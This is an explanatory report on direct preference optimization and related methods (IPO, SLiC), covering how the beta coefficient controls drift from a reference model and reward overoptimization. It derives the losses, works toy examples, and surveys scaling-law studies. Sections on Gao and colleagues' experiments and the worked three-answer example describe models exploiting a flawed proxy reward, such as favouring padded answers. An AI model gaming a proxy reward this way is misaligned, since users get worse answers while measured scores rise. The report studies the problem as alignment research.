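# The beta parameter and overoptimization in direct preference optimization

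## How DPO and IPO turn a KL penalty into one parameter

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), until then the main procedure for turning raw text predictors into assistants. Researchers group DPO with related methods, such as identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), under the name direct alignment algorithms.

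DPO and IPO start from an existing model, the reference model, and penalize the new model for drifting away from it. A single parameter, usually written beta, sets the strength of this penalty, with a larger beta making it stronger. Drift matters because preference data are only a rough record of what people value. Past some point, further training makes the answers worse while the training objective still improves, a problem known as overoptimization.

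DPO's loss follows from the RLHF objective by a few lines of algebra, so the older procedure is the place to begin.

### Learning from comparisons with a reward model

In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. This supervised fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference. Developers next ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and fit a separate network, the reward model, to those choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

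Fitting a reward model takes an assumption that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things by paired comparison. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and it sets the chance that a person prefers answer W to answer L at

P(W preferred to L) = σ(r(x, W) − r(x, L)),

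where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores win equally often. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap counts: adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, a triviality on which DPO turns out to depend. Developers then look for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average of

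−log σ(r(x, W) − r(x, L))

over all pairs, with W now standing for the preferred answer and L for the rejected one.

For the reinforcement learning, write p(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and q(y|x) for the probability that the reference model gives to it. Training maximizes

(average reward of the model's own answers) − beta × KL(p, q).

KL(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model in training, p, and the reference model, q. It is the average of log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)] over answers sampled from p, with the logs summed over all the tokens of an answer. It is zero only when the two models are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. At a KL of 3 nats, a typical answer from the trained model is about twenty times as probable under that model as under the reference.

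Rafailov and colleagues gave two reasons for subtracting a penalty from the reward. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data, and without a penalty the language model can also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The accuracy problem matters more here. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score new answers from a language model that keeps changing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reward model may give high scores to poor answers outside its training data, and the language model then learns to write more of them.

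### How Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimization

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quantified this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Tracking true quality throughout training would have been expensive because it required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. Whatever it scored higher was by definition better. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and graded the results with the gold model. They deliberately made the gold model larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*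 (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

They applied the optimization in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual algorithm for the job), with the KL penalty switched off in nearly all runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Either way the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward followed

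R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, and
R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues call the two constants alpha and beta. This report uses a and b instead, because their beta is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Roughly, a describes the gain and b the damage. Under the reinforcement learning law, quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(a/b), so the whole gain is gone by the time the KL divergence is about seven times its value at the peak.

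This law cannot be right at the very start of optimization, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but the other forms they tried fitted worse. They tested the best-of-n law more stringently. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats, and only afterwards ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still predicted the gold reward well.

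As the proxy reward models got bigger, b shrank smoothly enough to predict the height of the peak in true reward. For reinforcement learning, a stayed the same. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from the training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

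If the proxy were the gold reward plus well-behaved random error, optimizing it would make the gold reward rise less than the proxy reward, but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the comparisons, so a proxy can learn that longer is better without limit, and the language model then becomes verbose well past the point where extra length helps.

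Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only made training settle earlier along the curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much as stopping early would have done. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their other training settings. Taken at face value, it means that in their setup the coefficient determined where training settled on the curve but could not improve the curve itself.

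They found no simple law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since derived one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their model treats optimization as a kind of selection among random draws. Picking the best of n draws produces a KL of roughly log n nats. If the draws come from a bell curve, the best one lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so the gain grows with the square root of the KL. But a dataset of M comparisons gives only limited information about which draws are good. They proved that the achievable gain scales with the square root of either the allowed KL or log M, whichever is smaller.

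Their experiments support this. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on those labels, and the law fitted the results with an R² between 97% and 99%. Because the justified drift grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats, so more data does little to reduce the need for the penalty.

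### The derivation of DPO

The methods described so far use two trained networks and a reinforcement learning loop. DPO removes the loop and the reward model by solving the KL-penalized objective analytically.

Take any reward function r. Among all possible models, the one that maximizes average reward minus beta times KL is

t(y|x) = q(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x),

that is, the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of q(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/beta) over every possible answer, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, divide the objective by beta and rearrange it into

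log Z(x) − KL(p, t).

Z(x) does not depend on p, so the optimum is where the KL term is zero, which happens only when p equals t.

In this solution beta sits under the reward, so a small beta exaggerates differences in reward and a large one mutes them. Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) runs over every string the model could write. The trick in DPO is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

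r(x, y) = beta × log [t(y|x) / q(y|x)] + beta × log Z(x).

Any reward function can thus be written in terms of the model that is optimal for it. The awkward Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. In the gap it cancels:

r(x, W) − r(x, L) = beta × m, where
m = log [t(W|x) / q(W|x)] − log [t(L|x) / q(L|x)].

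The quantity m is the log-ratio margin: how much more the model has raised the preferred answer, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. What remains is to put beta × m in place of the reward gap in the loss for fitting a reward model, with the language model in training, p, in the role of the unknown optimum t. The result is the DPO loss, the average over the dataset of

−log σ(beta × m).

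Minimizing the DPO loss is ordinary supervised learning. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the model in training and two from the frozen reference, with no need to sample answers or train a second network. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives the objective in the same form, with the same beta.

The derivation also leaves behind an object that looks like a reward model. The implicit reward of an answer is

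beta × log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)],

the term that stands where the learned score used to stand. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this loses nothing in principle. Under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model matches some implicit reward up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone, and such a shift alters neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model. Hence their subtitle, which calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

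Azar and colleagues showed that DPO and RLHF share the same optimum even when human preferences do not obey the Bradley-Terry model, provided that the reward-fitting loss has a finite minimum. This result assumes perfect optimization. The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is measured on answers that the trained model writes, whereas the DPO loss uses only answers in the dataset. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the trained model's drift from the reference model on dataset answers tracks the true KL well when the two models are close, but less reliably as they move apart.

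The choice of reference model also matters, because the derivation assumes that people compared answers sampled from it. Most developers instead reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models. When the model that generated the answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers and using the result as the reference. This reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

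### The IPO and SLiC losses

Azar and colleagues thought the weak point of DPO was its reward. If every rater prefers W to L, or if the dataset holds only one judgement on the pair, as is common, W's observed win rate is 100%, and only an infinite gap in scores reproduces it. An infinite reward outweighs a KL penalty of any finite strength, so the ideal DPO solution gives L a probability of zero whatever the value of beta. Ordinary RLHF avoids this partly by accident, because a real reward model never fits the data well enough to output infinite scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

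IPO replaces the unbounded score with a bounded one: the probability that an answer beats another answer drawn from the data. The penalized objective is otherwise the same, with a coefficient that Azar and colleagues write tau. The closed-form solution carries over, and now the margin between two answers should equal the difference between their probabilities of winning, divided by tau. To learn this from labelled pairs, IPO counts each pair twice, once in the order W, L with a target of 1/tau and once in reverse with a target of 0. The two squared errors balance halfway, which leaves

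IPO loss = (m − 1/(2 tau))².

Training therefore aims at a definite margin and pulls the model back if it overshoots.

SLiC reached a similar place from another direction. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used the loss

max(0, δ − log p(W|x) + log p(L|x)) − λ log p(T|x),

in which δ is a required margin and T is a good target answer. The reference model does not appear in it. The term weighted by λ is plain supervised fine-tuning, which holds the model near its starting point as a KL penalty would, and it saves keeping a second copy of the model in memory. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, then divided each probability by the reference model's, and so obtained the version that later comparisons with DPO tend to use.

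Tang and colleagues noticed that all three are textbook classification losses applied to the same quantity, beta × m.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Name in statistics |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−beta × m)) | logistic loss |
| IPO | (beta × m − 1)² | squared loss |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − beta × m) | hinge loss |

The IPO row in the table has its minimum at a margin of 1/beta, while the formula that Azar and colleagues derived has it at 1/(2 tau), so the table's beta equals twice their tau. Both conventions are valid, and published numbers use both. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) and Tang and colleagues put the target at 1/beta. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, keep tau and the factor of two. *BPO* (2024) keeps the factor of two but calls the coefficient beta, and *Explicit Preference Optimization*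 (2025) calls it lambda.

Two papers can both report IPO with a beta of 0.1 when one trains towards a margin of 10 nats and the other towards 5. Relative to the reference model, the first target multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 22,000, and the second by about 150. Comparing IPO results across papers therefore requires converting each beta to its target margin first. The meaning of beta also needs checking, since Zhao and colleagues use it for the margin in their hinge loss, and Aouad and colleagues use it for the noise in the preference labels.

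### Why so much rests on beta

A developer who worries about overoptimization in RLHF can use a larger reward model, train it on more comparisons, regularize it more strongly, or check its scores against an independent judge as the policy trains. Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model, so most of these options are unavailable. The learning rate and the length of training still affect how far the model drifts, but beta is the only parameter that explicitly controls how hard training pushes the model towards what an imperfect set of preferences appears to favour.

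Liu and colleagues describe beta as reflecting trust in the reward model, with a small value if that model is accurate and robust and a larger one otherwise. Their own method still had a reward model, so they could use two coefficients where DPO uses one. The first, which they set to 0.5, controlled how strongly sampling favoured high-reward answers, and the second, set to 0.05, scaled the margin inside the loss. In DPO, beta sets both the penalty for moving away from the reference model and the factor that converts a log-ratio into a predicted preference, so a developer cannot change one without the other.

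The original DPO experiments did little to explore this. Rafailov and colleagues tried beta values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 on a small task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, where DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL. On summarization, they reported that they had not meaningfully tuned beta. On dialogue, they tracked the win rate during training, which is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a baseline answer. The win rate peaked fairly quickly and later fell a little.

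In their closing discussion, they wondered whether that slip was a case of reward overoptimization. Gao and colleagues could have settled such a question by plotting the proxy's score against the gold score, but DPO has no separate proxy to score. The 2023 paper left open how overoptimization appears when there is no separate reward model.

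## What beta controls in theory

In the exact solution behind DPO, the model that best trades reward against the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

q(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/beta),

where q is the reference model and r the reward. When r is only a proxy for quality, lowering beta can first improve the answers and then make them worse. A model with three possible answers is enough to show why.

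### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives answer A to a prompt 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The proxy reward, learned from preference data, scores the three answers 0, 1 and 2. Their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5. The proxy correctly ranks A last but wrongly ranks C above B. C might be a padded version of B, and the proxy might have learned to reward length.

At beta = 1, the formula multiplies the three reference probabilities by e^0, e^1 and e^2, which gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their sum, 2.79, gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The average gold reward is then 0.29 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.56. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

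| Beta | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
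| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.61 |

At first, lowering beta mostly takes probability away from A, which is worthless, so quality improves even though much of that probability goes to C. By beta = 0.7, A has little probability left. Further gains in proxy reward come mainly from replacing B with C, and each replacement lowers gold reward by half a point.

As beta falls, the average gold reward rises exactly as long as the proxy and gold rewards are positively correlated across the model's current answers. In the example, this correlation reaches zero, and the gold reward stops rising, at a beta of about 0.67, where the KL is 0.63 nats. The same proxy can therefore be a good guide to the reference model's answers and a bad guide to the trained model's answers.

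The proxy reward rises in every row, so it can't be used to detect overoptimization. The models at beta 2 and beta 0.1 are equally good by the gold standard, although the KL of the second is about nineteen times as large. No value of beta produces a model that always gives B, the best answer. The reference model and the proxy determine a path of possible models, and beta sets the position on that path, as the KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

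### The scale of the reward

Doubling the proxy rewards to 0, 2 and 4 and doubling beta as well leaves the ratio r/beta unchanged, so every probability in the table stays the same. A beta of 0.67 was best in the example only because the proxy scores ran from 0 to 2, so a value of beta can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward.

A developer who uses RLHF can rescale the reward model's scores. In DPO, the preference labels set the scale of the reward through the Bradley-Terry model. If raters pick the better of two answers 73% of the time, the implied reward gap is 1, which corresponds to a log-ratio margin of 10 nats at a beta of 0.1. If they pick it 95% of the time, the margin is about 30 nats. To get the same model from both sets of labels, a developer would need a beta about three times as large for the second set.

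Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the beta in the DPO loss as λ/s, where λ is the coefficient of the KL penalty and s is the noise scale of the raters' judgements. The preference data determine only this ratio, so a sweep over beta cannot distinguish a stronger penalty from less noisy raters. A beta that worked on one dataset may therefore be too small or too large on another, even with the same reference model.

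The change of units calls for a larger beta if decisive labels should produce the same amount of drift. But if beta measures trust in the reward, as Liu and colleagues suggest, clear and reliable labels justify a smaller beta. The theory does not settle which consideration should take priority.

### The push on a single pair

The formula for the optimum describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Real training stops earlier, so the size of the steps along the way matters as well. For one pair with log-ratio margin m, the gradient of the DPO loss is a weight multiplied by a direction. The direction raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight is

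beta / (1 + e^(beta × m)).

The fraction 1 / (1 + e^(beta × m)) is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ordering of the pair, so pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

Beta appears twice in the weight, and the two appearances work against each other.

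| Margin m (nats) | Weight at beta = 0.1 | Weight at beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.00005 |

At the start of training, the model equals the reference and every margin is zero, so the gradient weight for beta = 1 is ten times the weight for beta = 0.1. At a margin of 3 nats, the two weights are almost equal. At 10 nats, the weight for beta = 1 is close to zero, while the weight for beta = 0.1 is still more than half its initial value.

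The same pattern appears in SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't use a reference model. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyzes SimPO's gradients and finds that a larger beta increases the gradient on pairs with a small reward gap and decreases it on pairs with a large one. At a gap of 0.5, the gradient is close to zero with a beta of 10 but still active with a beta of 5.

### Which direction causes drift

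Beta's double role helps explain why authors contradict each other about it. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, warns that a high beta amplifies updates and causes excessive drift, while a low beta makes gradients too weak to learn from ambiguous pairs. In *SP²DPO* (2026), larger values likewise mean stronger updates, and smaller values keep the model closer to the reference model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a large beta requires a large margin and so moves the model aggressively.

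Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the opposite view, describing a small beta as the aggressive setting and a large one as conservative. *TPO* (2024) likewise states that a smaller beta lets the model move further from the reference model, and uses this to explain why DPO's average score on a mathematics task rose from 50.9 to 51.8 as beta fell from 0.5 to 0.01.

Rho is right about where training ends up, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* has the relation backwards. A model needs a margin of 3 nats to predict a label with 95% confidence at beta = 1, and 30 nats at beta = 0.1. Chai's method raises beta when the measured KL exceeds a target, which also fits the conservative reading better than it fits the accompanying warning. Chai and *SP²DPO* correctly describe the early part of training.

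How long the early part lasts depends on the amount of training. Take plain gradient descent on a single pair, and assume that each step moves the margin in proportion to the weight. Let one unit of training be the amount that would move the margin by 1 nat if the weight were 1. After T units, the margin m satisfies

beta × m + e^(beta × m) − 1 = beta² × T.

| Units of training | Margin at beta = 0.1 (nats) | Margin at beta = 1 (nats) |
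|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 6.9 |

At first, the model with the larger beta moves about four times as far. At 100 units both have moved equally far, and at 1,000 units the model with the smaller beta has moved three times as far. Chai trained for only 120 steps on roughly 300 pairs, so its run may well have ended before the order reversed. The calculation leaves out a good deal, most importantly that thousands of pairs share the same parameters and that the effect of a step on the margin changes as the model moves.

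Kruzhilov observed the reversal in a real model, Qwen3-4B, trained with plain stochastic gradient descent on the HelpSteer3 preference data. As the weight formula predicts, the first gradients were proportional to beta, to within 2% across a twentyfold range. The final drift, however, peaked at an intermediate beta. At a beta of 0.0005 the model barely left the reference, at 0.002 the KL reached 0.83 nats per token, and at 0.01 it fell back to 0.54. Over a 300-token answer, 0.83 nats per token adds up to about 250 nats, which is a very large drift.

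To explain the peak, Kruzhilov supposes that training on a pair stalls once its weight drops below some tolerance t, which stands for gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting the weight equal to t gives the margin at which the pair stalls:

(1/beta) × log(beta/t − 1).

If beta is less than 2t, the weight starts below the tolerance t and the model never changes. The margin is largest when beta is about 4.6t and shrinks as beta grows beyond that. In the HelpSteer3 runs t was about 0.0006, so the margin peaks at a beta of about 0.003. DPO users normally choose values between 0.01 and 0.2, above that peak, where a larger beta means less drift. But the tolerance rises as the learning rate falls, so a low enough learning rate can move the peak into the normal range.

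Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant therefore does not change the step, so the beta in front of the weight cancels. Kruzhilov worked out that the cancellation fails only when beta is so small that the gradients become comparable to the tiny constant Adam adds to its denominator. At the start of training, this threshold was about 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B and 0.00001 for Mamba-2, a smaller model with a different architecture. Both thresholds are at least a thousand times smaller than the beta values normally used.

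Adam does not cancel the differences in weight between pairs. At beta = 1, a pair with a margin of 10 nats has about one ten-thousandth of the weight of a new pair, while at beta = 0.1 it still has more than half. So a small beta keeps pushing apart answers that the model already separates well. With Adam and a beta in the normal range, the better rule of thumb is that a lower beta means more drift, at least in runs long enough for the margins to grow.

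The training loss does not measure how far a model has drifted from the reference, because it depends only on the product of beta and the margin. Halving beta and doubling the margin leaves the loss unchanged. Kruzhilov trained one model with a beta of 0.01 and another with a beta of 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL from the reference differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points.

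As a remedy, Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by beta and subtracting a constant. This keeps the same minimum, removes the factor of beta from the front of the gradient, and makes the stalling margin shrink steadily as beta grows. In eight paired runs on HelpSteer3, with learning rates matched to compensate, the change made no significant difference to model quality.

### When one answer always wins

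In the examples so far, every pair had a finite reward gap, but the implied gap is infinite when one answer wins every recorded comparison. Azar and colleagues based their argument for IPO on this case. Its effect on training can be seen from the DPO loss.

For a pair in which W always beats L, the loss keeps falling as m grows and never reaches a minimum, so beta no longer sets a value at which the margin stops. It still sets how fast the margin grows. In the single-pair calculation above, each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3/beta nats to the margin in long runs, which is 2.3 nats at beta = 1 and 23 nats at beta = 0.1.

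When raters disagree, the loss again has a minimum at a finite margin. If W wins 80% of the comparisons, the average loss is lowest where beta × m equals log 4, which is a margin of 1.4 nats for beta = 1 and 14 nats for beta = 0.1. Datasets seldom record such disagreement. Azar and colleagues point out that a pair with a true win rate of 80% can easily look unanimous when only a few people have judged it. With three independent raters, all three prefer the better answer 51% of the time.

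They also object to how the Bradley-Terry score treats near-certainty. Raising an answer's win rate from 50% to 73% adds 1 to its score, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. The optimization therefore gives a negligible improvement in win rate the same weight as a large one.

IPO's squared loss does have a minimum for such a pair, at a margin of 1/(2 tau), where tau is the penalty coefficient. The hinge loss in SLiC also stops increasing the margin once it reaches a set value, but unlike IPO's loss, it never reduces a margin that exceeds that value.

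Azar and colleagues worked out a simple case in which the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and raters always prefer the first. The DPO optimum gives the first answer a probability of 1 for any beta. The IPO optimum gives it σ(1/(2 tau)), which is 99% at tau = 0.1, 62% at tau = 1, and approaches 50% as tau grows.

They then trained a toy model with three answers and one recorded comparison for each pair. One answer won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 steps with Adam, DPO had put all the probability on that answer at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong.

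Their only evidence comes from these toy models, and they left language models to later work. Language models are a more favourable case for DPO because they use the same parameters for every pair. They cannot fit each pair separately, and conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the margins. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping also helps. Their argument shows that the DPO loss itself does not guarantee a limit on the margins. A later section covers experiments on how far the margins grow in practice.

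IPO also avoids the confusion over direction, because a smaller tau gives both a larger initial gradient and a larger target margin. Kruzhilov notes that the gradient has size 1/tau at a margin of zero. In the published algorithm, Azar and colleagues multiply the loss by tau, which makes the initial gradient the same for every tau and leaves the target margin unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, implementations with and without this factor will train at different speeds for the same tau.

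If each pair appears once in the data, IPO aims for the same margin on every pair, whether the preferred answer is slightly or vastly better. Rho argues that this can be too conservative on the most informative pairs.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) raises a different problem with IPO, which adds its fixed margin to whatever preference the reference model already had. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 3,000 times as likely as the preferred one (a gap of 8 nats) and the target margin is 5 nats, a model that fits the pair perfectly will still make the rejected answer about 20 times as likely. Overturning the reference model's worst mistakes requires a larger margin, which allows more drift everywhere else.

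### How sampling changes the IPO solution

With enough comparisons of the same answers, IPO has an exact optimum of the same form as DPO's. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

q(y|x) × e^(w(y)/tau),

where w(y) is the chance that y beats an opponent drawn from the answers in the data. The choice of opponents is part of the objective. Azar and colleagues draw them from whatever model produced the data, while *Explicit Preference Optimization* defines the same reward with opponents from the reference model.

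The mix of sampled answers can even reverse the ranking. Suppose raters prefer B to A 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 95% of the time, so B beats both of the others head to head. If 60% of the sampled answers are A and 20% each are B and C, B wins 58% of its comparisons and C wins 75%, because C does so well against A. With tau = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of C over B by about 5.5. If only 10% of the samples are A, and B and C share the rest equally, B wins 55.5% and C wins 50%, and IPO favours B.

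Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this problem is general. For any fixed way of sampling answers, there are preferences under which one answer beats every other but IPO does not rank it first. Whenever such an answer exists, some way of sampling does make IPO rank it first, but finding that way requires knowing the preferences in advance. They write the penalty as 1/beta, so in their paper a large beta means a weak penalty.

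They also found a class of preferences, including every case in which the Bradley-Terry model holds, for which IPO ranks the answers correctly however they are sampled. Sampling still affects how far the model moves. They proved that, under a further condition on the preferences, drawing more of the comparisons from the better answers widens the gaps between answers in the final model, so the same tau yields a more concentrated model. DPO does not have this sensitivity when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, which is rare for real preferences. In that case, the optimal margin between two answers depends only on their own reward gap.

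Sampling matters more when the model generates its own training data, because each round of training changes the answers compared in the next. Calandriello and colleagues studied a version of IPO that draws both answers of each pair from the model in training. This version settles where the model is the best response to itself in a game where two players each try to give the preferred answer and incur a KL penalty for departing from the reference model. Chen and colleagues proved that when developers also update the reference model between rounds, the process can oscillate without settling or collapse onto very few answers, depending on how aggressive the updates are.

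### A fixed margin is not a fixed KL

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, dispute the view of IPO's defenders that its target keeps the model near the reference. They argue that the loss limits only the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the margin and the loss unchanged, but it changes the KL divergence, which depends on the probabilities of all the answers the model can give.

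Suppose that, in the first example, the data contain only comparisons between A and B, B always wins, and the target margin is 1 nat. One model that meets the target exactly gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. C's probability is unchanged, and the model's KL from the reference model is 0.10 nats. Another model gives them probabilities of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90. It also has a margin of 1 nat between B and A and an IPO loss of zero, but its KL is 1.16 nats, and it nearly always gives an answer that nobody has judged.

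Azar and colleagues concede the same point in an appendix. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum assumes that the data include every answer the reference model can give, and they show that without this assumption infinitely many models minimize the loss. No preference dataset for a language model comes close to including every answer, because the possible answers are practically unlimited. The DPO loss has the same problem, since it also depends on the model only through the margin. Which solution training finds then depends on the starting point, the optimizer, and how the network generalizes from the few answers in the data to all the others.

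Jiang and colleagues propose to close the gap with a term that acts directly on the probabilities. The term is the average log-probability that the model in training gives to the reference model's fine-tuning data, so it penalizes the model for lowering the probability of similar answers. SLiC's supervised fine-tuning term has a similar effect. With the added term, Jiang and colleagues' method needs no copy of the reference model during training. The term's coefficient sets how strongly the model is restrained on text outside the preference pairs, which the margin in DPO and IPO does not directly constrain.

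## Theory of overoptimization when the data cover few answers

In RLHF, moving probability onto an unusual new answer immediately raises the KL penalty. But the DPO and IPO losses change only if the margin of some pair in the dataset changes, and Jiang and colleagues criticized IPO for this gap.

In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues gave this objection a general form, which rests on how few of a model's possible answers anyone has compared.

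### Many models with the same loss

Every possible answer to every prompt has a log-ratio to the reference model, and the loss depends on these log-ratios only through the difference between the two answers in each comparison. The summarization dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used has about 92,000 comparisons, while a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^47 different ten-token answers to a single prompt. The comparisons therefore leave nearly all the log-ratios undetermined, just as a system with far fewer equations than unknowns has no unique solution. In linear algebra this is known as rank deficiency.

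Rafailov and colleagues adapted a proof by Joey Hejna and colleagues to show that infinitely many models can minimize the loss, and that some of them put most of their probability on answers that appear in no comparison. Given one model that minimizes the loss, we can make another by lowering the log-ratios of the compared answers without changing the differences between them, and giving the freed probability to an unseen answer. The proof requires that such a change to the log-ratios exists. Rafailov and colleagues treat this as the harder condition to meet, but subtracting the same amount from the log-ratio of every compared answer to a prompt always meets it.

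Their example has one prompt and three answers. One rater prefers y1 to y2, another prefers y2 to y1, and nobody has judged y3. With margin m between y1 and y2, the DPO loss over the two comparisons is

−log σ(beta × m) − log σ(−beta × m).

The loss is lowest when the margin m is 0, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39, for any beta. If the reference model gives all three answers the same probability, every model that gives them probabilities (e, e, 1 − 2e) has a margin of zero.

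| Probabilities of y1, y2, y3 | DPO loss at any beta | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (reference) | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 1.39 | 0.99 |

The RLHF objective would not score these models equally. If the reward model gave all three answers the same score, only the KL penalty would differ between models, and the best model would be the reference. In DPO, each model in the table is the exact KL-penalized optimum for its own implicit reward. The last one is optimal for a reward that places y3 above the other two by beta × log 98, or about 4.6 × beta. At beta = 1 this gap is extreme, and raters would choose y3 over y1 99% of the time. At beta = 0.1 the gap is 0.46, and they would choose y3 only 61% of the time. Beta doesn't change which models minimize the DPO loss, but when beta is small, a modest error in the implicit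 reward of an unseen answer is enough to make the model give that answer almost always.

IPO's squared loss has the same minimum at m = 0. SLiC's hinge loss constrains the margin less, because on these two comparisons it is flat for every margin between −1/beta and 1/beta. At beta = 0.1, the model can therefore favour either answer by up to 10 nats without increasing the loss.

Training won't necessarily end up at a bad minimum. In the example, a model that starts at the reference is already at a minimum and will not move.

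### A tree with one comparison

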